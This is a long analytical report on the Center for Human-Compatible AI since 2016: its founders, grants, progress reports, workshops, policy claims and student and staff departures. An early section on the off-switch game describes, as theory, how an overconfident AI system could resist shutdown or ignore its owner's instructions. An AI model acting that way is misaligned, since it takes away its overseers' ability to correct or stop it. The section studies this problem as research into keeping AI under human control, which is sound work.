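# How the Center for Human-Compatible AI has developed since 2017

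## The center, its leaders and its funding

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how people can keep control of artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig, launched it in August 2016. A five-year grant of $5,555,550 funded the launch, and CHAI announced the grant that month in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) describes the aim as reorienting AI research toward "provably beneficial systems", meaning machines that can be proved to benefit people and that people still control even when the machines match or exceed human decision-making.

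CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR) and has branches at the University of Michigan and Cornell University. The branches date back to the founding team, which included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley; Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell; and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). Andrew Critch, a mathematician then on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, also helped set up the center, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. He also helped launch the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that has since hired staff and bought equipment for CHAI.

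### The standard model and the assistance game

Russell's starting point is a complaint about how people build AI. Designers write down an objective, the machine pursues it, and everyone assumes that the objective is complete and correct. Russell calls this the standard model. His everyday example is the software that picks what people see on social media. Its fixed objective is to maximize "engagement", and Russell blames it for pushing users toward extremes. (He offers this as an illustration and cites no study for the political effect.)

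In the standard model, the designer settles a machine's objective in advance. The alternative has three parts: the machine's objective is to help people get the future they prefer, the machine is explicitly uncertain what they prefer, and what people do is evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced the mathematical version, the assistance game, in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a person and a machine share a payoff that depends on the person's preferences, and the machine keeps learning about those preferences from the person while it runs.

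The best-known result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If it waits for the owner, who knows which case holds and blocks the action only if it is harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 3.2 is the expected loss that the owner's veto removes. A robot whose only goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone, so its designers don't have to program obedience as a separate rule.

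All of that gain comes from the robot's doubt. If its confidence in the good case rises from 0.6 to 0.99, waiting is worth only 0.08 more than acting, and even a small penalty for delay would make acting the better choice. A fully confident robot gains nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to ask, and if it is wrong the owner loses 8. Russell concedes in the 2020 report that a system with a "misspecified prior", meaning wrong starting beliefs, may come to think that it knows human preferences perfectly and can then still resist shutdown. He claims only that the off-switch paper has "taken a bite out of" the problem.

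The example also assumes an owner who never errs. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability *e*, whichever case holds, the expected value of waiting is 6 − 9.2*e*, and the robot does better by ignoring its owner once *e* passes about 0.35. *Should Robots Be Obedient?*, a companion paper from 2017, treats this trade-off in general terms and concludes that the best-performing system is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn. Russell infers from it that economic pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes disregard their users' instructions. The theory therefore gives people control only if the machine has the right kind of uncertainty and the people are reasonably good judges of what they want.

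### Russell and Nitzberg

Russell, CHAI's faculty director, broadly provides the research program and the public argument for it, while Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, runs the organization. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* set out the center's mission for general readers, and most of the postdoctoral fellows listed in CHAI's *Our People* work under him. Since 2022 he has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public. Nitzberg oversees operations and strategic direction and advises on what technology means for policy, according to The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*.

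Nitzberg came to the post mainly from industry. By CHAI's account, Nitzberg began studying AI in the early 1980s as a "stowaway student" at MIT and wrote a Harvard PhD on computer vision and human perception in 1991 under the mathematician David Mumford. Nitzberg then worked at companies in fields including portfolio optimization and theatre. The last was the Blindsight Corporation, which made assistive technology for people with low vision and where Nitzberg was founding chief executive. Amazon's subsidiary A9 acquired Blindsight, and Nitzberg became A9's director of computer vision products. A profile on the website of the research group FAR.AI, *Mark Nitzberg*, also lists time at Bell Laboratories and Microsoft.

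The Org dates Nitzberg's appointment at CHAI to February 2017, about six months after the center's launch. The month is probable rather than certain because The Org aggregates career profiles. Nitzberg, CHAI's chief administrator, is also head of strategic outreach for BAIR, the larger lab that includes CHAI.

An executive director's work is less publicly documented than a professor's, so it is hard to say which of CHAI's activities Nitzberg is responsible for. For example, CHAI's staff page lists two research associates who worked on AI policy. Livia Morris's projects were to "catalog and synthesize legislative information about AI", and Julia Morris's were to make AI policy more transparent. This sounds like a policy tracker, which would fit Nitzberg's advisory role, but neither entry names a supervisor.

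Both directors have also led the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit that grew out of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Russell chaired the steering committee that began work on it in May 2024, and it became a legal entity that November, according to CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. The Org lists Nitzberg as interim executive director from October 2024. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, a summary of a webinar on the association's plans for 2026, lists Russell as president pro tempore and Nitzberg still as interim executive director. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI* gives the same titles in a version from June 2026, though a wiki copy can easily be out of date. It is unclear whether Nitzberg still held the interim post in late 2026.

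The association raises its own money. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1,950,000 in July 2026 for general support. That is nearly as much as CHAI's main donor gave the center in an average year, and the same two people lead both organizations.

### Who pays for the center

Russell already had research funding before 2016. Open Philanthropy, which made the center's founding grant, listed about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency. It understood that most of this money was committed or soon would be, and that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funds. Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year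 and eventually about $7 million a year. The founding grant provided $1.1 million a year.

Open Philanthropy funded the center more to build the field of AI safety than to get any particular theorem. It thought a well-funded center at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and help the subject gain acceptance within mainstream machine learning. It also judged Russell more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. Still, it gave only a 50 percent chance that two years later the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Berkeley staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's account before publication, so it is a good source for the amounts but a weaker one as an outside judgment of the center.

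The center's funding was renewed in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years to expand research and student training. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives the date and amount, and the page of Open Philanthropy, which works with Good Ventures, lists the same amount. The grant came to about $2.4 million a year, double the earlier rate but only a third of the budget Russell had sketched in 2016.

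The other large source is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a small group of donors, chiefly the investor Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. The table lists the two funders' grants that name CHAI and have a published amount.

| Date or round | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
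| After August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate student and postdoc research |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers hired by BERI; support for CHAI |
| Second half of 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | UC Berkeley Foundation | $779,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
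| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | UC Berkeley Foundation | $898,000 | Critch's work at CHAI |
| Second half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $498,000 | BERI's collaboration with CHAI (two donors) |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it |
| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $500,000, later $1,050,000 | Stipends, software and computing for interns |
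| Second half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $168,000 | BERI's collaboration with CHAI |
| First half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $631,000 | BERI's collaboration with CHAI |

These grants total about $23.6 million, and Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 87 percent of that. The total leaves out two earlier Open Philanthropy grants to BERI, from July 2017 and January 2019, along with government research money and private gifts that no donor has published. It also leaves out some small donors. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) includes $48,000 for hiring research engineers, and Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* lists CHAI as a grantee.

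Sources often give a lower total. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists the center's funding up to June 2022 as over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, just under $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $120,000 from EA Funds. The Open Philanthropy figure appears to cover only direct grants to the university. Those now total $17.7 million, probably because Open Philanthropy updated the amount of its 2021 grant in April 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund figure matches the one grant the fund made to CHAI under the center's own name. It omits almost $1.4 million that the fund had recommended by June 2022 for Critch's work at CHAI and for BERI's collaboration with the center.

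BERI received about $4.2 million of the money in the table, more than a sixth, and spent it on researchers, a computing cluster and paid internships for CHAI. Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, also works at CHAI as a BERI employee, according to CHAI. Counting only people on the university's payroll, or only gifts to the university, therefore understates the center's size.

Support continued after 2023, mostly as additions to earlier grants. Besides the April 2024 revision, Open Philanthropy raised the internship grant from $500,000 to $1,050,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* dates to May 2025. Some money also went to CHAI-linked professors for their own work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $365,000 in 2024 for Emma Pierson, a CHAI faculty member, and Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records $775,000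 from Open Philanthropy in February 2025 for Dragan's laboratory. Two grants are too few to show that donors now prefer individual laboratories to the center.

Russell describes gifts from organizations and individuals as CHAI's primary support. The assistance game was a long-term, uncertain attempt to rebuild the foundations of AI, and a five-year gift suits such research because it lets a professor take on doctoral students without winning a new competition every year or two. Open Philanthropy made this argument in 2016, when it said that long-term support would help Russell recruit. The alternative at the time was a National Science Foundation grant of $7 million to $10 million over ten years, which Russell had applied for and Open Philanthropy thought very competitive.

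Relying on Open Philanthropy exposes CHAI to one donor's plans. If the donor changed its priorities, the center's students, postdocs, interns and engineers would be affected first. They depend much more on gifts than Russell and the other professors, whose university posts do not depend on CHAI. The published grant descriptions do not indicate that Open Philanthropy chose individual research projects. Its influence shows in the center's size and in the decision to pay for a computing cluster or a class of interns. A subtler risk is that relying on a funder worried about catastrophic AI gives the center a reason to describe its work in those terms, whatever its students are writing about.

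The five-year period of Open Philanthropy's January 2021 grant ended in January 2026, although the money may last longer. In November 2025, the funder's list of grants to Berkeley showed no newer grant to the center, but it did show grants to other Berkeley projects on AI risk, including $2,587,634 for computing resources. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving (University of Waterloo, *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant*, 2025), may have renewed its support since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended no grants to CHAI by name in its 2025 or 2026 rounds.

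## What the progress reports of 2020, 2022 and 2023 record

Donors publish what they gave CHAI, but the center's own progress reports, three documents by Russell and his staff, are the main source on what it did with the money. *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020) covers the center's first four years. *CHAI Progress Report 2022* (Russell, 2022) covers July 2020 to December 2021, and *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) covers May 2022 to April 2023. None of the three covers January to April 2022.

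The 2020 report is the most informative. Over 38 pages, Russell explains each line of research, why he thinks it matters and what CHAI planned to do next. The 2022 and 2023 reports are mainly lists of papers, talks and appointments. Some of the 2020 plans succeeded. Students wanted to start a podcast, and one of them launched it that December. The annual workshop grew, as Russell had intended. He also planned an online seminar series for research centers around the world, or at least across North America, but neither later report mentions one.

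The reports appeared 19 and then 13 months apart, so they are only roughly annual. CHAI's progress-report page still showed the 2023 text in August 2026, and there is no sign of a public report from before 2020 or after 2023. CHAI may still report to its donors privately. The file name of the 2020 report includes the word "public", so another version may have existed.

| | 2020 report | 2022 report | 2023 report |
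|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016 to September 2020 | July 2020 to December 2021 | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Faculty investigators | 9 | 9 (repeated from 2020) | – |
| Affiliate faculty | 18 | 18 (repeated from 2020) | – |
| PhD students | about 25 | about 25 (repeated from 2020) | – |
| Staff | 5 | 5 (repeated from 2020) | – |
| Papers | – | 54 | 32 |
| Completed PhDs | – | 6 | 4 |
| Postdocs added | – | 1 | 3 |
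| Affiliates added | – | 8 | 4 |
| Graduate students added | 6 (fall 2020 only) | 8 | 2 |

A dash means that the report has no comparable figure.

### Papers and degrees

The 54 papers in the 2022 report average 3.0 a month, and the 32 in the 2023 report average 2.7. The drop may not be real, because the first figure covers papers by "CHAI researchers" and the second only papers by "CHAI student researchers". The two rates would be equal if professors and affiliates had published four papers without a student in the later period.

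It is also unclear how Russell arrived at 32. The 2023 report lists 40 publications, excluding journalism and interviews, with 13 under Russell's name, 12 under affiliates, 4 under research fellows and 11 under graduate students. Two papers appear twice, and one entry has an author but no title. A paper on learning from recorded data had already appeared twice in the 2022 list and is listed again in 2023 because a journal had since published it.

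The lists also include papers that have little to do with controlling AI. The 2023 list has one on diagnosing hepatitis B and another on the economics of legal markets. This is normal for a university center, whose members have other interests and employers, but it makes the totals a poor measure of how much safety research CHAI produced.

The 2022 report's count of six completed PhDs is probably one too high. Russell lists six destinations for the graduates, including Oregon State University, but the only person in the report who went there, Karthika Mohan, had finished a postdoc at CHAI rather than a PhD.

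### How many people

The opening pages of the 2022 report repeat those of 2020 almost word for word, including the headcount, so the report is not evidence of CHAI's size in 2022. A few pages later, Russell announces eight new affiliates and mentions no departures. The figure of 18 affiliate faculty could still be right only if about eight had left. In the copied text, Russell also promises an account of the center's "first four years", although CHAI was by then in its sixth, and refers readers to a "Future Plans" section that exists only in the 2020 report.

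The 2022 report names eight new affiliates, but some of them already had ties to CHAI or Berkeley. The author Brian Christian had been affiliated with CHAI since early 2017, according to Russell's 2020 account, and four others were already professors at Berkeley. In 2023 Russell gives only totals for the new postdocs, affiliates and students. The two people he names as hires, a senior scientist and a policy fellow, belong to none of those groups.

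By a rough estimate, the number of PhD students fell from about 25 in September 2020 to about 20 by April 2023. Russell reported the first figure, which included a record six students who had joined that semester. The eight who joined between July 2020 and December 2021 presumably include those six, which leaves only two for 2021. Two more joined in the year to April 2023. That makes four arrivals after September 2020, against nine completed PhDs (five in the first period, not counting the postdoc, and four in the second).

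The estimate is fragile because it assumes that Russell counted students the same way each time, and it misses anyone who came or went in early 2022 or left without a degree. Still, Russell had hoped in 2020 for a "modest expansion" in PhD students. According to both later reports, CHAI "continued to grow", but the growth they document is mostly in affiliates and events.

### The workshops

The clearest growth was in the annual workshop, which brings together professors, students, people from industry and policymakers who work on AI safety or are considering it. Attendance figures for 2017 to 2021 and for 2023 come from Russell's reports, the 2022 figure from CHAI (2022) and the 2024 figure from CHAI (2024). The only figure for 2026 is the number of people the center planned to invite, from CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

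| Year | Attendance | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 | In person |
| 2018 | 50 | In person |
| 2019 | 90 | In person |
| 2020 | 150 | Online |
| 2021 | over 150 | Online |
| 2022 | nearly 145 | In person |
| 2023 | over 200 | In person |
| 2024 | over 200 | In person |
| 2025 | no figure | In person |
| 2026 | about 250 invited | In person |

CHAI's published agenda for the 2025 workshop has no year, but its weekdays match June 2025. Sources differ slightly on one of the early attendance figures. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation to donors, gives 85 attendees for 2019.

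Attendance in person more than doubled between 2019 and 2023. The increase partly reflects wider interest in AI safety, but also how many people CHAI chose to host. In 2020 Russell described the list of participants as "highly curated" from the recommendations of earlier participants. Hosting more people also costs more. Founders Pledge put the cost of an in-person workshop at about $1,000 per attendee, or around $200,000 for a meeting of 200. For the 2026 workshop, CHAI also invited anyone to propose a poster and guaranteed a place to the presenter of each accepted one.

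The 2023 report leaves out the June 2022 workshop, although it took place during the reporting period. Russell describes the June 2023 workshop, which took place after the period ended and after the report's date of May 31, so someone evidently added to the text later. He calls the 2023 workshop the largest ever, and CHAI says the same of the 2024 workshop. Both claims can be true, but each gives attendance only as "over 200", so the increase may have been just a few people.

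Russell writes that a little over 50 percent of participants in the 2020 workshop reported making significant changes to their work as a result. He doesn't give the number who answered, the wording of the question or an example of a change. If all 150 participants answered, that is about 76 people, but if only 40 did, it is about 21, or 14 percent of those who attended. People who got something out of a workshop are also more likely to fill in its survey. The report came out within months of the event, too early to know whether any change lasted. It is reasonable to believe that the workshop influenced some researchers, but the 50 percent figure is weak evidence.

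In October 2022 CHAI held a smaller workshop, its first with government funding. The US National Science Foundation supported the weekend meeting in Berkeley on "provably safe and beneficial AI". The 51 attendees included specialists in formal methods (the use of mathematics to prove that software meets its specification), control theory and safety engineering, along with philosophers, lawyers and people from defense and health care. A sister workshop, held online, dealt with the ethical principles that AI systems should follow, while the Berkeley group worked on how to build systems that follow them.

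The mix of people fits Russell's view that AI should meet the standards of proof engineers apply elsewhere. Russell does not give the size of the grant or the research agenda the workshop was supposed to produce, so the results are hard to judge.

### Claims of influence on policy

CHAI's public reports changed in tone as governments began to regulate AI. In 2020 Russell cited written comments on a European checklist for trustworthy AI and on US guidance for regulators, as well as advice he had given to many governments. By 2023 he was writing that regulation had gone from hypothetical to real and that CHAI was "deeply involved in shaping" it.

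The best support for this is a dated list of Russell's meetings in the first half of 2023. They include a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street, talks with OECD officials about how to define AI, and visits to several congressional offices in Washington. The list shows that policymakers wanted to hear from him. In the report's summary, Russell names Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the members of Congress he engaged with, but the entry in the list is for a meeting with Schumer's staff.

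Russell's boldest claim is that his involvement was "instrumental in elevating recommender systems to 'high-risk'" under the European Union's AI Act. Recommender systems are the programs that choose what people see on social media and similar services. The Act permits high-risk systems but subjects them to duties such as risk management and human oversight.

The Act had not yet been adopted when Russell made the claim. Earlier that month, committees of the European Parliament had backed a draft that put the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list. Negotiators later dropped that category, and it is not on the list in the law the EU adopted in 2024. At most, then, Russell helped to shape Parliament's opening position. He cites "multiple calls" with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators, which show that he had access to them. The report gives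 no evidence that he influenced the draft, such as an amendment that used his wording or a legislator who credited him.

Jonathan Stray, CHAI's senior scientist for recommender systems, co-wrote a brief for a US Supreme Court case about Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The case concerned whether that protection extends to targeted recommendations. Stray and his co-authors argued that liability should depend on whether a platform contributed to harm, whatever type of algorithm it used. They thought a rule against particular algorithms would discourage companies from developing better ones.

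Russell writes that the brief came up in oral argument and that the Court "ultimately agreed" that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong approach. In fact the Court declined to rule on Section 230 in that case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, because the plaintiffs seemed to have little or no valid claim in the first place. CHAI's side avoided the ruling it feared, but the Court did not adopt its argument. (Elsewhere in the same report the case is still "upcoming", another sign that staff assembled the text from older news items.)

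### Outside assessments

CHAI has an obvious interest in presenting itself well in its progress reports, and an outside assessment could correct for that. The best known is the recommendation from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving. According to EA Forum, Founders Pledge recommended CHAI and three other organizations in its report on safeguarding the long-term future. It praises CHAI's papers, its training of students and its standing at a leading university. That standing is the most important part of its argument, as it was in Open Philanthropy's case for the founding grant.

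Founders Pledge's recommendation largely repeats the opinion of Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, so it gives donors little independent evidence about Open Philanthropy's grants. On technical research, Founders Pledge defers to Daniel Dewey and cites a collection of suggestions for donors that Open Philanthropy's staff made in 2017, when CHAI was about a year old. The headcount comes from a message by CHAI's leadership and matches the 2020 report. Founders Pledge is open about most of this, and also discloses that it has received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

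Founders Pledge makes a stronger claim about the theory than CHAI does. It says the 2016 paper on the assistance game contains a proof that the approach leads to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". Russell claims only that such machines are provably beneficial "under some conditions".

Academic reviewers have examined the work more independently. Russell explains that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences so that its approach would not stay confined to a small safety community. Many were accepted, and some won prizes. A paper on how robots should model human behavior won best technical paper at a leading conference on human-robot interaction in 2020. But reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and original, not whether it changes how people build AI, which was CHAI's aim. Russell wrote in 2020 that the field was unlikely to give up the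 standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice.

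## Students, staff and departures in the staff list and career records

CHAI's progress reports stop in April 2023. For later years, the main public source on who works at the center is its list of people. On September 6, 2026, the list included 20 current PhD students, one master's student and 15 former PhD students, most with a short biography.

Staff seem to add newcomers to the list without updating older entries. The list includes a student who started in fall 2025, but Johannes Treutlein, who started in 2022, is still described as a first-year student. Jiahai Feng appears both as a PhD student since 2023 and as a "rising senior at MIT". The list is therefore better evidence that someone was once at CHAI than that they are still there.

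### Students by starting year

The table counts current and former students by the year they began their PhDs. It leaves out five former students who started before 2016 and two, Daniel Filan and Lawrence Chan, whose entries give no starting year.

| PhD began | Current students | Former students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
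| 2020 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These totals don't show how many students joined CHAI each year, because some people have dropped off the list and others came to the center partway through a PhD. Rohin Shah, for example, began at Berkeley in 2014 and came to CHAI in 2017. The totals also differ from the progress reports. Russell counted six arrivals in fall 2020, one more than the list has.

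For 2022, by contrast, the list shows more new students than Russell reported. Four people on it began in fall 2022, but he reported two new graduate students in the year to April 2023. Treutlein and Erik Jenner name Russell as their adviser. He may have left out the other two because one works under Pieter Abbeel and the other names no adviser. If the list is right about 2021 and 2022, CHAI had about 23 PhD students in April 2023, not the 20 or so that the progress reports imply.

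The figure of 20 for September 2026 is probably too high. The last PhD student with a dated departure is Olivia Watkins, who left in spring 2024. Scott Emmons also finished, apparently later, and is now listed as an affiliate. About nine students completed PhDs in the 30 months that the last two progress reports cover. At that rate, about eight would have left between spring 2024 and September 2026.

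The usual length of a PhD also makes it likely that some of the seven students who started in 2019 or 2020 and are listed as current have finished, which would put the real total in the mid-teens. They have already had at least six years. The 13 former students whose starting and leaving years are both listed took about five and a half years on average, and only two took as long as seven. It is unconfirmed whether Micah Carroll and Cassidy Laidlaw, who started in 2020, or Jenner and Treutlein are still at Berkeley.

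Fewer students seem to have joined recently. Twelve of the listed students began in 2020 to 2022 and six in 2023 to 2025. Unrecorded departures cannot explain the difference, since removing people who have left would mostly shrink the older groups. But the staff may have been slow to add new students to the list, and six is a small number to infer a trend from.

### Where former students work

The next table sorts the former PhD students by the employer CHAI lists for them. It omits Filan, who works at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, because Filan has no leaving date.

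| Employer | Left by 2022 | Left in 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | – |
| AI safety nonprofits | Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI), Lawrence Chan (METR) |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta | Rohin Shah (Google DeepMind), Smitha Milli (Meta) | Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI) |
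| Other companies | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | – |

Including Filan, the total is three people at universities, five at safety nonprofits, five at the large AI developers and two at other companies. The list of former students omits three people who belong in the later group, so it is incomplete evidence for CHAI's apparent shift from producing professors to producing employees for AI companies. Russell names two of the three among the 2022–23 graduates: Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad, who took a postdoc at Berkeley. The third is Emmons, who went to Google DeepMind.

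Adding these three weakens the contrast, since four of the eight later leavers work for companies, compared with four of the nine earlier ones. But the kind of company has changed. All four in the later group are at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, while only two of the earlier group are at a large AI developer.

The list also gives each person's latest known job, and people who left earlier have had more time to change jobs. Gates planned to do a postdoc at Stanford before joining FAR.AI, and Gilbert planned to do one at Cornell Tech. Fisac spent a year at the self-driving car company Waymo before starting at Princeton. Some entries are also out of date. CHAI still lists Alex Turner, a research fellow in 2022–23, at Google DeepMind, but *Why I Left Google DeepMind* gives Turner's account of leaving.

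### Anca Dragan and Andrew Critch

The departures most likely to have weakened the center are those of two senior researchers, although neither has fully left.

Anca Dragan was central to CHAI's early technical work. She and Russell taught a course on human-compatible AI in spring 2016, before the center opened. In 2020 Russell listed 20 papers and technical reports as the Berkeley group's main research outputs. Dragan is an author of 14 of them, twice as many as Russell, who also wrote or co-wrote two books on the list. The six students who arrived that fall came to study with one or both of them.

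In *Optimized Misalignment*, a December 2023 talk published by FAR.AI, Dragan (2023) announced that she was "taking a leave" from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She explained that AI had become capable enough that she should work on alignment in industry as well. She would stay in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the company was expanding its safety group. Some of her students were still in her Berkeley lab.

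Two months later, TechCrunch reported that she would split her time between the company and the university. The two accounts are compatible, since a professor on leave can still advise students. An undated FAR.AI profile, *Anca Dragan*, lists both her DeepMind title and her post as an associate professor at Berkeley. *Anca Dragan*, an undated page from the University of California research institute CITRIS, describes her as running the InterACT Lab, her research group. The lab received a grant in February 2025, more than a year after her announcement.

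Dragan therefore seems to have taken a second job and kept her professorship. How she divides her time in late 2026 is unconfirmed. CHAI still lists her as faculty, but her entry does not mention Google DeepMind, so it is weak evidence about her current role.

Andrew Critch worked full-time at CHAI from 2017 to 2021 and by April 2022 was there about one day a week. The rest of his working time goes mostly to Encultured AI, a company he co-founded and runs. Tech Policy Press' *Andrew Critch* describes it as a small video game company focused on AI. According to MATS's *Andrew Critch*, the company now does business as HealthcareAgents, which suggests it has changed its line of work.

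At CHAI, Critch advised students and taught a 2018 course with Russell on the safety of highly capable AI. He also did much to widen the center's research beyond the case of one person and one machine. He and David Krueger wrote a long report on how 29 areas of AI research relate to the risk of human extinction. A main concern in the report was that AI systems built by different organizations might interact in dangerous ways, and Russell said that studying this would be a significant part of CHAI's future research.

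Russell's 2020 plan for multi-agent research listed two lines of work, one by Critch and one by Michael Dennis, then a PhD student. By mid-2023 Critch was at CHAI one day a week and Dennis had graduated and gone to DeepMind. Cooperation among several agents was still one of the five research areas in the 2023 report, and several current students list it as an interest. For example, Niklas Lauffer studies learning among multiple agents, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who started in 2025, holds a fellowship in cooperative AI.

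No public source shows directly what the center lost when Dragan and Critch reduced their time there. Critch cut back around the turn of 2022, close to the four months that no progress report covers, and Dragan went on leave after the last report. The best available clue is who supervises the students. Of the 20 current students on CHAI's list, 12 are listed with a Berkeley adviser, and 11 of those are listed with Russell, alone or jointly. Only Carroll is listed with Dragan, and nobody is listed with Critch. The other eight students have no adviser listed, so Dragan may have more students than this suggests.

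Depending so heavily on one professor is a risk for the center, particularly one with as many other duties as Russell. Postdocs take on some of the work, and Ben Plaut and Khanh Nguyen, for instance, have both supervised interns. But most of the postdocs also work under Russell, and postdocs normally leave after a few years.

### Staff and newer faculty

The administrative staff has always been small, so one departure can leave a whole function unstaffed. Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director, went to OpenAI and is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare. Sarah Otis is now assistant director, but her staff list entry has no biography or starting date.

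Caroline Jeanmaire was director of strategic research and partnerships from 2019 to 2021 and then began a PhD in public policy at Oxford. She ran the center's external relations and worked on building a research community around AI safety. Nobody on the current list has her title. The staff section now has three people (Otis, Mark Nitzberg and Russell's assistant). Russell reported a staff of five in 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

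Two research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, also left CHAI in 2021. According to her biography, Wild helped support a research team. The only research engineer now listed, Ian Baker, works with Jonathan Stray, the senior scientist for recommender systems. Engineers matter to a group like CHAI because students' experiments often need more software than one student can comfortably write and maintain. BERI employees, who do not necessarily appear on CHAI's list, may have taken over some of the engineers' work.

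The faculty has changed less. The list now has ten professors, one more than in 2020. Joseph Halpern of Cornell, a member of the founding team, is no longer listed, and Emma Pierson and Serina Chang have joined. Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo are still members but moved from Berkeley to Princeton years ago. With Pierson and Chang, the center has five faculty members at Berkeley, though that count includes Dragan.

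Pierson and Chang do not replace Dragan's expertise. Pierson works on inequality and health care, and Chang on public health and human behavior. Both use machine learning, but neither biography mentions AI alignment. No current student names either of them as an adviser, though this may change, since Pierson planned to take her first Berkeley PhD students only in fall 2025.

For now, affiliates elsewhere in the university are the closer substitutes. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor of statistics and computer science, works on making machine learning reliable and aligned with human values. Nika Haghtalab, who studies the theory of machine learning, already advises a CHAI student jointly with Russell. Affiliates can supervise students well, but they have their own groups and are not obliged to carry out the center's research program.

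### Whether the departures were a loss

In 2020 Russell presented former students as one of CHAI's outputs. He named Sadigh, Fisac, Hadfield-Menell and Shah, who had taken influential jobs and whom he expected to contribute to AI alignment. By his count, 33 of Sadigh's 44 papers since July 2016 were directly related to CHAI's goals, as were 12 of Fisac's 21. He believed that Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk on AI misalignment and CHAI's alternative to the standard model.

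It is reasonable to judge a university center by what its former students do, because students are supposed to leave, and a small center can influence more research through the people it trains than it could fund itself. Some of CHAI's former students taught or supervised people who later came to study or work there. Julian Yocum studied under Hadfield-Menell at MIT before starting a PhD at CHAI in 2024. Erdem Bıyık earned his doctorate with Sadigh at Stanford, came to CHAI as a postdoc and is now a professor at the University of Southern California. Jenner was an intern under Gleave before he became a PhD student.

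CHAI's share of the credit is harder to establish. All four people Russell named began their PhDs before the center existed. Sadigh came from another professor's lab, worked with Dragan, and finished about a year after the launch. Shah changed fields, from programming languages to AI safety, but according to his biography he joined CHAI after becoming convinced that the problem mattered. The center gave him a valuable place to work on it, but may not have changed his mind. Talented Berkeley students would also have had good careers without CHAI.

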